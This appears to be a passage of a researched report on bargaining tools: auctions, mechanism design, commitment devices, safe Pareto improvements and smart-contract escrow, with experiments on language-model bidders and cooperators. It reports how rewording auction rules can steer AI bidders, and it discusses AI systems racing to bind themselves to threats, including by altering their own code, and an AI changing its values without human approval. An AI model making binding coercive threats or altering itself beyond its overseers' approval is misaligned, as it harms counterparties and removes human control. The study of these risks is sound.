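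A machine's behavior can also leak information. An observer can infer an answer's length from how long it takes to produce, and can see which patients' records a program looks up. Duddu and He pad every answer to the same length and make the model read the whole database for every question. This reduced an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record from 63% to 5%, but they say the approach becomes impractical beyond 100,000 records.

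Secrecy can also protect people who should not have it, such as members of a price-fixing cartel, and a proof of how someone voted would help vote buyers. Trask and colleagues add that a malicious company could train a system on people's perfectly encrypted online activity, without anyone reading the data, and use the system to manipulate them.

### Broken seals

In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the hardware seals that extracted secret signing keys from current Intel server chips and let them forge attestations that passed as genuine. The attack required physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD say their seals are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

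The owner of a data centre can get physical access to its machines much more easily than a hacker on another continent can. Sealed chips may therefore be good enough for a company that wants to protect its data from other customers of a reputable cloud provider. They are much weaker as proof to a rival state, which would suspect the machine's owner. Bogetoft and colleagues objected in 2009 that a sealed box would still put all the private data in one place, and that somebody would have to install, update and manage the box.

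One response is to split a secret among sealed chips from several providers, so that a thief needs at least k of them. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, k providers might conspire to steal a secret worth ω and divide it equally. Each breach has a chance p of being noticed, and a provider that is caught pays a penalty C. The theft goes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^k, so it doesn't pay as long as

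ω ≤ kC × (1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k.

With a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of $10 million, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to about $1.1 million, and three can safely hold one worth up to about $11 million. But nobody knows the chance of detection, p. If an owner can read out the keys without leaving a trace, p is zero, and under the formula the chips can't safely hold a secret of any value.

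## Mechanism design: rules under which truthful reporting pays

Cryptography can keep a buyer's price limit secret, but it can't stop him from entering a false one. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, looks for rules under which he would gain nothing by lying.

A mechanism is a set of rules that determines who gets what, and who pays how much, based on what the participants report or do. A participant has a private value for an item if only she knows what it is worth to her and nothing the others know would change that worth. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting her private information truthfully. In the strong version, called strategy-proofness, honesty is best whatever the others do, while in the weak version it is guaranteed to be best only if the others are honest too.

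### A bid that decides who wins but not the price

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ana values a painting at 70. Her gain depends on her own bid and the highest rival bid.

| Highest rival bid | Ana bids 60 | Ana bids 70 | Ana bids 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 65 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

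In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth 70 to a bidder, bidding 60 never lowers the price she pays when she wins, and it makes her lose the painting when the highest rival bid is between 60 and 70. Bidding 90 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 70 and 90, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. The economist William Vickrey explained in 1961 that her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does.

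If the winner paid her own bid instead, an honest bid would never gain Ana anything, and she would have to guess how far below her value she could bid and still win. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, her best bid in theory is two thirds of her value, or about 47, provided that the others do the same. Skill at predicting rivals' bids would therefore help her in this auction, though it gains her nothing in a second-price auction.

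Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended Vickrey's idea to joint decisions of any kind. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each participant reports what every possible outcome is worth to her, and the organiser picks the outcome with the highest total value. Each participant then pays an amount equal to the loss she causes the others, which is the total value they would have had without her minus the total value they have now.

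Suppose a village must choose between a northern and a southern bypass. The northern route is worth 60 to Ana and nothing to her neighbours. The southern route is worth 25 to Ben, 20 to Cem and nothing to Ana. The northern route wins by 60 to 45. Ana pays 45 because, without her, the village would have chosen the southern route, which is worth 45 to the others. She gains 15 after the payment.

Honesty is best for her because her payoff equals

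(her true value for the chosen outcome) + (the others' reported values for it) − (what the others would have had without her).

She can't influence the last term. The organiser picks the outcome with the highest sum of reported values, so if her report is true, he is maximising her payoff. A lie could only steer him towards an outcome that leaves her worse off. But the 45 has to leave the group, because if Ben received a share of it, he could increase his share by exaggerating how much he wanted the southern route.

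### Why honest rules can't close every deal

The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to test every possible way of haggling to find the best one. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain it with a go-between. In any bargaining game where each party has settled on its best strategy, each could instead tell the go-between its value in confidence, and he could work out the moves it would have made and carry them out. If a party could gain by lying to him, it could also have gained in the original game by playing as if it had the false value, so its strategy would not have been its best. Every bargaining procedure therefore has an honest equivalent with the same results, and if no honest mechanism can achieve something, no bargaining procedure can. The honest version's results are no better than the original's, since the go-between does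 the bluffing on the parties' behalf.

Suppose a seller values a small firm at $0.4 million and a buyer values it at $0.6 million. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the buyer pays $0.4 million and the seller receives $0.6 million. Each gains $0.2 million, but the trade creates only $0.2 million in total, so someone else has to cover the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives.

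Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can give both parties reason to report honestly, leave both willing to take part, do without outside money, and still bring about every trade in which the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Their theorem applies when the two parties' values are independent and each could fall anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's.

To see why, suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and every worthwhile trade goes through. A buyer with value b then trades with probability b, the chance that the seller's value is lower. He could pose as a buyer with a slightly lower value and keep the difference whenever he trades. To remove that incentive, the rules must let his expected gain rise with his value at a rate equal to his chance of trading, which gives him at least b²/2. This averages 1/6 over all buyers, and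 sellers need another 1/6 for the same reason. But worthwhile trades create only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best mechanism in this case produces a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If d is the difference between the two values, the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which is 9/64. That is about 84% of the 1/6 that would be gained if every worthwhile deal went through.

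A simple game reaches this limit. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. The owner of the small firm would ask for about 0.52 and the buyer would offer about 0.48, so they would miss a deal worth 0.2.

A fixed price does nearly as well. In *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, Kang and Vondrák (2019) consider a price of 1/2 that each side can only accept or refuse. Neither side's answer affects the price, so each does best by answering honestly, whatever the other does.

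| Rule | When they trade | Share of worthwhile deals made | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade, with outside money | b > s | 100% | 100% |
| Best rule without outside money | b ≥ s + 1/4 | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | s < 1/2 < b | 50% | 75% |

Kang and Vondrák also prove that, if both values come from the same distribution, a fixed price equal to that distribution's average secures at least half of the possible gain. Dark pools, which are private share-trading venues, often work similarly, taking their price from the midpoint of the prices quoted on public exchanges. The two parties must not be able to influence the price, because if a mediator set it after listening to them, they would again have a reason to mislead the mediator.

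The theorem has limits. If both sides know that the buyer's value is above 0.5 and the seller's is below it, a price of 0.5 always works. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade. The losses also shrink towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Treaties and mergers usually involve several issues at once. Economists have studied such negotiations much less than single-issue ones, according to *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026).

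### What this means for AI mediators

An AI mediator between one buyer and one seller is another set of rules, so the theorem covers it, however intelligent it is. If it closes every deal that the parties' reports make possible, a party will sometimes gain by lying. For example, if the mediator always proposes the midpoint of the two reported limits, a buyer with value 0.6 who faces an honest seller gains 0.09 on average by being honest too. If he claims that his limit is 0.4, he loses some deals but gets better prices in the rest, and gains 0.12 on average.

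The mediator could instead apply the best honest rule. The owner of the small firm would report 0.4 and the buyer 0.6, and the mediator would have to announce that there was no deal, despite knowing that one was possible. If it let the deal go ahead, later users would learn to shade their reports. The rule also fails if the two parties expect to keep talking afterwards. A less strict designer might accept some lying and aim for rules under which it is seldom profitable, gains little, or is profitable only in situations that a party can't easily recognise.

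A mediator can also get around the theorem by finding out the parties' values itself. It could check them, for example by reading a signed offer from a rival, or infer them from the parties' messages, tone and past behaviour. Inferring them raises the same problem as AI judges do, because the makers can use the same skill at reading people for other purposes. Rules that reward truthful reporting work without that skill, but they necessarily rule out some deals, which gives people a reason to want mediators that have it.

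### Whether people notice that honesty pays

Medical graduates in the United States get their first hospital posts through a national matching programme. Each applicant ranks hospitals, and a computer works through the lists.

1. It sends each applicant to her first choice.
2. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number of its posts, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected applicants go to their next choice, and a hospital that prefers one of them drops someone it was holding.
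4. The process ends when nobody receives a new rejection.

No post is final until the matching ends, so an applicant loses nothing by ranking a long shot first. Honest ranking is her best strategy whatever the others do, though the hospitals have no such guarantee. Yet Rees-Jones (2018) found that a non-trivial fraction of applicants submitted rankings that did not match their preferences, as Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) report in *Engineering Simplicity*.

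People make similar mistakes in second-price auctions. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in laboratory experiments Kagel and Levin published in 1993, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value and only 27% matched it.

The economist Shengwu Li (2017) proposed an explanation. He called a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a participant could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. An ascending clock auction meets this condition. The price rises until only one bidder remains, and she pays the price at which her last rival left. Suppose the item is worth 70 to Ana and the price has reached 50. If she plans to stay until 70, the worst that can happen is that she gains nothing. If she leaves at 50, the best that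 can happen is also that she gains nothing.

The sealed-bid version fails the test. At worst, an honest bid gains Ana nothing, while at best, a bid of 90 gains almost 70, if the rivals bid next to nothing. To see that the honest bid is as good, Ana has to notice that it would have won at the same price in that case.

Li tested the idea by having people play both formats. In the sealed-bid version, about half of the bids were honest and about 40% were too high. The clock produced more honest bids. Shah and colleagues reconstructed the bids in this and a later experiment from published summaries. They estimate that the average error was about 9% of the average value in sealed bids and between 3% and 4% with a clock that showed when rivals left. These figures are approximate, but the error was smaller with the clock in all their simulations.

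Li's definition explains only part of the improvement. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses a "passive clock", which bidders watch while the rules remain those of a sealed-bid auction. Li's definition predicts no improvement from this display, because the worst-against-best comparison still fails. But the display removed about half of the difference in errors between the two formats, so how an organiser presents a rule matters as well as the rule itself.

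### Language models as bidders

Companies that let AI agents bid for them will need to know whether the agents understand such rules. Zhu and colleagues tested four older language models in auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. All four bid too low, by between $0.50 and $5.30 on average, whereas people usually bid too high. The models' most common written plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. They carried this strategy over from auctions where the winner pays her own bid, where it makes sense, to a rule where it is a mistake. With an ascending clock, the average shortfall was between $0.10 and $1.20.

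Telling the models that their bid determined whether they won, but not what they paid, reduced the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.95. Telling them to think about what the others would bid, which the game was designed to make unnecessary, raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. Neither effect was significant in a stricter test that treated the four models as the only independent observations.

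More capable models made almost no errors under the standard rules, and GPT-5's bids were exactly honest. The researchers also tried another correct description of the same auction, which called the winner's payment a "price to win" set by the other bids. GPT-5 was unaffected, but the average error of Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid honestly until then, rose to $8.70. In many of its plans, it worked out the best bid for an auction in which the winner pays her own bid. An organiser who writes the instructions could steer some AI bidders this way without breaking any rule or saying anything false.

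### An auctioneer who invents a bid

Ana bids 70 in a second-price auction, and her strongest rival bids 50. The auctioneer announces that somebody bid 69 and charges her 69. She can't tell that he is lying, because a rival could well have bid 69. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes this trick as the auctioneer posing as a buyer. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) points out that he could even charge her the full 70 and claim a tie. If she expects that, she is in effect paying her own bid, so bidding her true value is no longer her best strategy and she has to guess how much lower to bid.

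In *Credible Auctions* (2020), Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call a mechanism credible if its operator can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no single participant could detect. Their main result for the sale of one item, as described in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), is that no sealed-bid auction can earn the seller as much as possible, make honesty the best strategy and also be credible. An auction in which the winner pays her own bid is credible, since a made-up rival can't change her price, but bidders gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them. An ascending auction is credible and makes honesty the best strategy, but it takes many rounds. If the auctioneer pretends that a rival is still bidding, he has to let the price keep rising without knowing the real bidder's limit, and he loses the sale if she drops out.

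Small changes can undo this protection. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (2026) shows that when prices rise in steps, an ascending auction's credibility depends on the order in which the auctioneer questions the bidders. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers a seller who has private information and can cheat by manipulating reserve prices and the timing of the sale. Of the three common formats that Akbarpour and Li had found credible, only the ascending auction remained so in this setting. Cryptography can also protect bidders, since an operator who can't read the bids, like those who ran the Danish sugar beet auction, doesn't know which false bid to invent.

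An AI mediator's operator has the same opportunity. In the sale of the small firm, he could tell the buyer that the seller won't accept less than 0.58, tell the seller that the buyer won't go above 0.42, and keep the difference of 0.16. Neither party could detect this alone, but they would catch him if they compared what he had told them.

### Bidders who agree beforehand

The second-price rule that makes honest bidding safe also makes a cartel stable. Suppose the three bidders for the painting value it at 70, 65 and 30. If all three bid honestly, the first wins and pays 65. If the second agrees to stay away, the first pays only 30, and they can share the saving of 35. The second has no reason to break the agreement, because the first still bids 70 and he would have to pay that much for a painting worth 65 to him. If the winner paid her own bid, the first would have to bid just over 30 to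 make the saving, and the second could secretly bid 32 and win.

The village vote is even easier to rig. Ben and Cem can each claim that the southern bypass is worth 100 to him. South then wins, and neither pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have been enough. If Ben had lied alone, he would have paid 40 for a road worth 25 to him. Strategy-proofness protects only against people lying individually. Outsiders can also defeat it with side contracts that pay participants to misreport.

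### Persuading people before they report

A dealer who convinces Ana that the painting is a lost Vermeer can raise the value she places on it from 70 to 500, and she will then honestly bid 500. The rules reward her for reporting what she believes, however she came to believe it. So when bidders report their beliefs more reliably, a false belief leads more directly to a high price.

Honest bidding is also less safe when an item's worth depends on facts that other people know. If several oil companies bid on the same field, the one with the highest estimate wins and has probably guessed too high, so a company that bids its honest estimate tends to lose money. Economists call this the winner's curse. A company can also profit by misleading its rivals about the field. In Shah and colleagues' second-price auctions, GPT-5-mini's bids differed from the ideal bid by an average of 0.2% when values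 were private and about 15% when the item was worth the same to everyone, though the latter figure rests on only 30 bids.

Within these limits, rules that induce truthful reporting leave participants less room to deceive each other than haggling does. A buyer who faces a fixed price or an ascending clock auction gains nothing by pretending to be poor, and a seller gains nothing by reading the buyer's face. People can still profit by deceiving bidders before they report or by cheating them as the operator, and bidders who have learnt to answer honestly may be less prepared for either.

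Truthful reports can also be used against the people who make them. A buyer who haggles reveals little about her real limit, but one who bids her true value in ten auctions leaves a record of what she would pay, which a seller could use in the eleventh. Danisco could have used the Danish farmers' bids in the same way. A strategy-proof rule protects an honest bidder only in the current auction, so she also needs assurance that nobody will keep or share her bids.

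## Commitment devices: binding promises and binding threats

A commitment device is anything that makes a promise or threat credible. For example, an auctioneer can promise a bidder that he will delete her bids after the sale, but she has little reason to believe him if he would lose nothing by keeping them. He could make the promise credible by giving a deposit to a third party, who would pay it to her if her bids turned up elsewhere.

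Giving up an option can help a person because others respond to what that person can do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one of them throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve because she no longer can. This tactic works only if the other driver sees her do it. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in the 1950s and in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

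### What backs a commitment

- Collateral: suppose both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma deposit 3 and lose it if they defect. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 3, and against a defector it earns 1 − 3 = −2 instead of 0, so both cooperate. If only one player pays a deposit, the other defects and earns 5.
- Reputation: a trader who cheats loses future customers. This does little to restrain anyone who no longer needs other people's goodwill, which Patell and Guest think might describe a state that gained overwhelming power from AI.
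- Law: courts punish breach of contract, but no court can reliably do this to a powerful state.
- Delegation: a seller can send an agent with irrevocable orders to refuse any price below 500. The buyer has to be sure that she can't secretly change the orders.
- Hardware: American nuclear weapons have locks that prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation. The locks restrain individual officers but not the government that controls the codes.

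### Cooperating only with those who do the same

One player's binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does is enough to secure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but if both players make conditional promises, the wording matters. If each promises to do whatever the other does, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one promises to match the other, who promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their promises. Nor can two shops that each promise to undercut any competitor by $50.

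Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, avoid the circularity by having each commitment respond to the other side's commitment, and not to its eventual action. In their example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each of them can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the husband gets:

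| His choice | She hires a flexible lawyer | She hires a tough lawyer | She has no lawyer and cooperates | She has no lawyer and is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| No lawyer, cooperates | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No lawyer, is aggressive | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

For each of them, a flexible lawyer is never a worse choice than any other. If both hire one, each gets 3, and neither can gain by switching. Two tough lawyers are also a stable outcome, because nobody can get more than 1 against a tough lawyer. The flexible lawyers have to recognise each other, since a tough lawyer who passed for a flexible one would get 5 for his client. Computer programs that can read each other's code could make this disguise harder.

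### The same device as a threat

Suppose Rosa and Karl can share 10 if they agree on how to split it. Rosa signs a binding commitment to give 10 to charity if she accepts less than 9, and shows it to Karl. He can now have 1 or nothing, so he takes 1.

If Rosa's threat works, she never has to carry it out, so she gives up nothing by making the undertaking. A promise that works still has to be kept, so a commitment device is less of a burden to its user when it binds a threat. Rosa hasn't deceived Karl, because the threat works only if he understands it, and designing the undertaking took no skill at reading people. Commitment devices therefore do well on the two tests about manipulation but badly on the test about coercion.

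Karl could have used the same device to defend himself. If he had first bound himself to refuse anything below 5, Rosa would have done best to offer him 5. But if he too had bound himself to "9 or nothing" before seeing her undertaking, they would both have got nothing.

This risk can be large even if both of them reason well. Suppose that neither can see whether the other has committed, and that they would split the money equally if neither had. If each commits with 80% probability, committing earns 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 on average and waiting earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, so neither can gain by changing strategy. They end up with nothing 64% of the time, and each gets 1.8 on average instead of 5.

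### Racing to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that advanced AI systems might face this situation on a much larger scale. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its actions gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and makes threats if it expects others to give in. Each such agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of anyone else's commitment. All would do better if they first learnt more about the world and each other, but any agent that waits risks having to submit to one that committed earlier.

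In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

Suppose A and B must divide ten units of land, and B can use only five. The Nash solution gives each of them five. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, A gets 6⅔ and B gets 3⅓, because A could hope for twice as much as B. If A has bound itself to fight for 6⅔ and B to fight for five, their demands add up to 11⅔ and they go to war, although each demanded only what it considered fair.

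One objection is that people rarely carry out costly threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can by changing its own code, and that it might have less to lose from retaliation or a bad reputation. Another objection is that a clever system would foresee the disaster. He answers that the pressure to commit early might lead it to act before it was clever enough to foresee it. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, and nobody has observed such a race between AI systems that could bind themselves permanently.

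The risk that commitments will clash depends partly on how quickly each party can see the other's. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If checking the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Instant verification would prevent this but would still reward the AI that committed first. A rule that no commitment binds until a waiting period has passed might help with both problems, but the parties would have to agree on it before either tried to commit first.

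### How many outcomes commitments can support

Kalai and colleagues proved that, in any two-player game with a finite number of moves, a suitable set of voluntary commitment devices can stabilize every average of the game's possible results that gives each player at least as much as it could secure by itself. "Voluntary" means that either player can still play the original game without committing to anything.

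In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. The stable outcomes therefore include mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, and mutual defection. They also include a deal in which B always cooperates and A cooperates a third of the time, so A averages about 4.33 and B averages 1. If B chooses any other device, A's device defects and B gets no more than 1.

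To choose the outcome, each player secretly picks a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and have both players cooperate if the result is below one third. Neither player can change the odds alone, because as long as the other player's number is random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

Commitments make good outcomes possible but don't guarantee them. In the preliminary paper *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) claims to have found a protocol that always leads to an efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. But the deal that gives A 4.33 and B 1 is also efficient, so efficiency doesn't protect B.

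The theorem also assumes that both players know all the payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to games with private information, using devices that reveal a player's secret only if the other player has made a suitable commitment.

### Whether requiring consent favours cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues suggested that multilateral commitments such as contracts, which bind only if everyone agrees, might favour cooperation over coercion. One argument for this is that unilateral promises of payment can fail to produce mutual cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A can promise B 1.10 for cooperating and then defect. B gets 1.10 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. A keeps 5 − 1.10 = 3.90, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to get AI models to cooperate,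 cites a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that one-sided payment offers will not produce cooperation in this game.

A contract that takes effect only if both players accept it can do better. Suppose it requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 3. Cooperating then earns 3 whatever the other player does, while defecting earns 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Both players gain by signing, since they would get 1 each without the contract.

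However, requiring consent protects people only from contracts that are worse for them than refusing. Rosa could bind herself to sign no contract that gives her less than 9, and Karl would then freely consent to a contract that gives him 1. If she could also threaten to burn down his house, he would sign something worse. Courts often provide a further safeguard by refusing to enforce contracts signed under duress.

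One-sided commitments aren't always threats. A money-back guarantee binds only the seller and helps the buyer, and in a divorce, each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer without asking the other. Some harmless-looking commitments hurt outsiders. Kalai and colleagues point out that if every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, each shop's best strategy can be to charge what a monopolist would. A shop that cuts its price wins no customers because the others match it automatically, so shoppers pay more.

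Contracts therefore favour cooperation mainly when nobody can make binding threats beforehand. An agent that can make both contracts and binding threats can use a threat to dictate the contract's terms.

### Contracts and mediators among AI models

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether such mechanisms work when AI models play for points. They used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own total. The models played four games:

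- a Prisoner's Dilemma;
- a three-player public goods game, in which each contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to every player;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5, both receive the lower price, and the one who named it takes an extra $2 from the other.

The study compared play without any mechanism against four kinds of help. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, partners changed, but each could see the other's recent record. A mediator was a third party with a published plan, and players could let it choose for them. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegated, but defect for a player who delegated alone. Contracts set payments based on the players' actions.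 The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts, and each could still decline to use the winning proposal.

In the results, 0 is what the players would earn if everyone defected and 1 is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored better.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switched |
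|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the partner's partners' records too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, though universal defection also remains stable. Reputation may have done badly because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

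Contracts produced the most cooperation on average, but the models didn't benefit equally. The version of Gemini that answered without reasoning first scored 1.14, more than it would have scored under universal cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56. Claude's average varied widely between games, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice. The inequality largely disappeared in the simulation as the models that occasionally defected became rarer.

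The experiment shows that these models can write and use multilateral agreements when enforcement is perfect and costs nothing. It doesn't show that such agreements are safer than one-sided commitments, because no model could bind itself to a threat. The models were also older than the best ones available by October 2026, and stronger models might bargain harder.

### Commitments made under pressure

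States might want similar devices to reassure rivals about AI. In the simplest model in Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint*, an American promise not to use overwhelming power against other countries holds only if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by breaking it. Spending money in advance to show good intentions doesn't work, because a government that planned to attack later would spend it too, to avoid being attacked first.

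One idea in the paper is to keep many American AI chips in a foreign country. The United States could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the Americans broke their word. But the loss might seem trivial if advanced AI had made the United States far richer. The United States might also take the chips back if it were strong enough to crush its rivals. Another idea is an automatic penalty, such as cutting the power to military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike, but this would give rivals a reason to fake evidence of a strike.

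Patell and Guest also warn that the ability to make such commitments might help adversaries coerce the United States into making particular ones. A mugger can take only what his victim is carrying, because the victim can break any promise to pay later. If that promise were unbreakable, the mugger would demand the victim's future wages as well.

The paper raises this as a question for future research and does not estimate how serious the danger is. It suggests focusing on mechanisms that work only for reasonable demands, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory, which the paper discusses elsewhere, comes close because it can back only one promise. Chips held abroad are riskier because they could back almost any promise, including one extracted by threats.

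### Making failed threats less destructive

If binding threats are hard to prevent, the parties might at least reduce the damage when a threat fails. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider people who let representatives, such as AI agents, negotiate for them. Normally each person would tell their representative to do as well as it can. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the people could all be made better off, with certainty, by agreeing on different instructions that rule out some strategies or value outcomes differently. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, after the economists' term for a change that benefits someone and harms nobody.

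One example is an agreement to simulate a war instead of fighting it. Suppose two states each demand 6 of 10 units of territory. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all 10, and each loses 4 in the fighting. They could agree to keep their demands but, if the talks fail, to simulate the war and honour the result. The winner would then get 10 instead of the 6 left after a real war, and the loser would get 0 instead of −4. Each state would be better off by 4 whoever wins, without having to agree on a fair split.

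A surrogate goal reduces the damage done when a threat is carried out. Suppose a shipping company, before letting its AI negotiate, makes the AI treat the smashing of a certain cheap vase as slightly worse than the sinking of a ship. An extortionist then does better to threaten the vase. The AI gives in as often as it would have if a ship were threatened, but when it refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the company loses only a vase.

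This doesn't stop extortion, because the company still pays as often as before. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees it as an advantage that these methods leave bargaining power unchanged, since neither side becomes easier to exploit. A victim of coercion may see this as the methods' main shortcoming.

Less destructive conflict may also encourage greed. A state that expected only 1 from a real war might have settled for 5, but if a simulated war is worth 5 on average, it risks little by demanding 6. Its rival will therefore agree to simulated war only if doing so doesn't raise the state's demands. To check this, the rival needs evidence of what the state would have demanded otherwise, which is hard to verify because it never happened. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements based on promises that are easier to check, such as a promise not to take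 certain actions, which others can see being broken.

The parties also have to choose among possible improvements. Each state would prefer a simulation that favours its own forces, so the original bargaining problem can return as a dispute about the rules. A realistic simulation would also need military details that both states want to keep secret.

A careless early commitment could rule out these methods. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to approve the change. The group plans to test whether AI models make or recommend such commitments, and reports that the models it has tried are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

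## Smart contracts and automated escrow

Collateral backs a promise only if someone reliable holds it. A smart contract can do this without a bank or a lawyer. It is a program that holds assets and moves them when coded conditions are met, and it runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. Anyone can publish a smart contract on a blockchain such as Ethereum, and people can then send money and instructions to its fixed address. Every computer in the network runs the program on each instruction and compares results with the others, so no single operator can skip a payment or invent one. Nobody, including the author, can change the program after it is published unless the author built in a way to replace it.

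### An escrow with two deposits

Suppose Mira is selling Theo a design file for a machine part for 100. The file is worth 150 to him, and a copy costs her nothing. If he pays first, she may not send the file, and if she sends it first, he may not pay. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) replaces the usual go-between with a contract to which both sides pay a deposit. The paper assumes that Theo already knows the file's hash (its digital fingerprint). With deposits of 30, the sale goes as follows.

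1. Mira publishes a contract that states the price and the hash, and pays in 30.
2. Theo pays in 130, which is the price plus his deposit.
3. Mira sends him the file, encrypted so that only he can read it and signed so that he can prove what she sent.
4. Theo compares the file's hash with the one in the contract. If he accepts, the contract returns both deposits and pays Mira.
5. If he complains, he submits the signed file and the contract computes the hash itself. If the hash is wrong, he gets his 130 back and Mira loses her deposit. If it is right, Mira gets the price and her deposit, and he loses his.

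The contract destroys any forfeited deposit, apart from processing fees, so neither side receives the other's penalty. If Theo submits a string that the contract can't decrypt, nothing shows which party produced it, so the contract destroys both deposits and the price. If he never answers, all 160 stays locked in the contract.

| Mira sends | Theo's response | Mira's payoff | Theo's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
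| The right file | Accepts | 100 | 50 |
| The right file | Complains falsely | 100 | 20 |
| The right file | Never answers | −30 | 20 |
| A wrong file | Complains with proof | −30 | 0 |
| A wrong file | Accepts | 100 | −100 |
| Unreadable garbage | Complains or never answers | −30 | −130 |
| Unreadable garbage | Accepts | 100 | −100 |

Theo does best by accepting the right file and complaining about a wrong one. Mira can foresee this, so she expects 100 from sending the right file and −30 from sending a wrong one, and she sends the right file. Without a deposit, Theo would end up with 50 whether or not he answered, so even a small deposit gives him a reason to confirm delivery.

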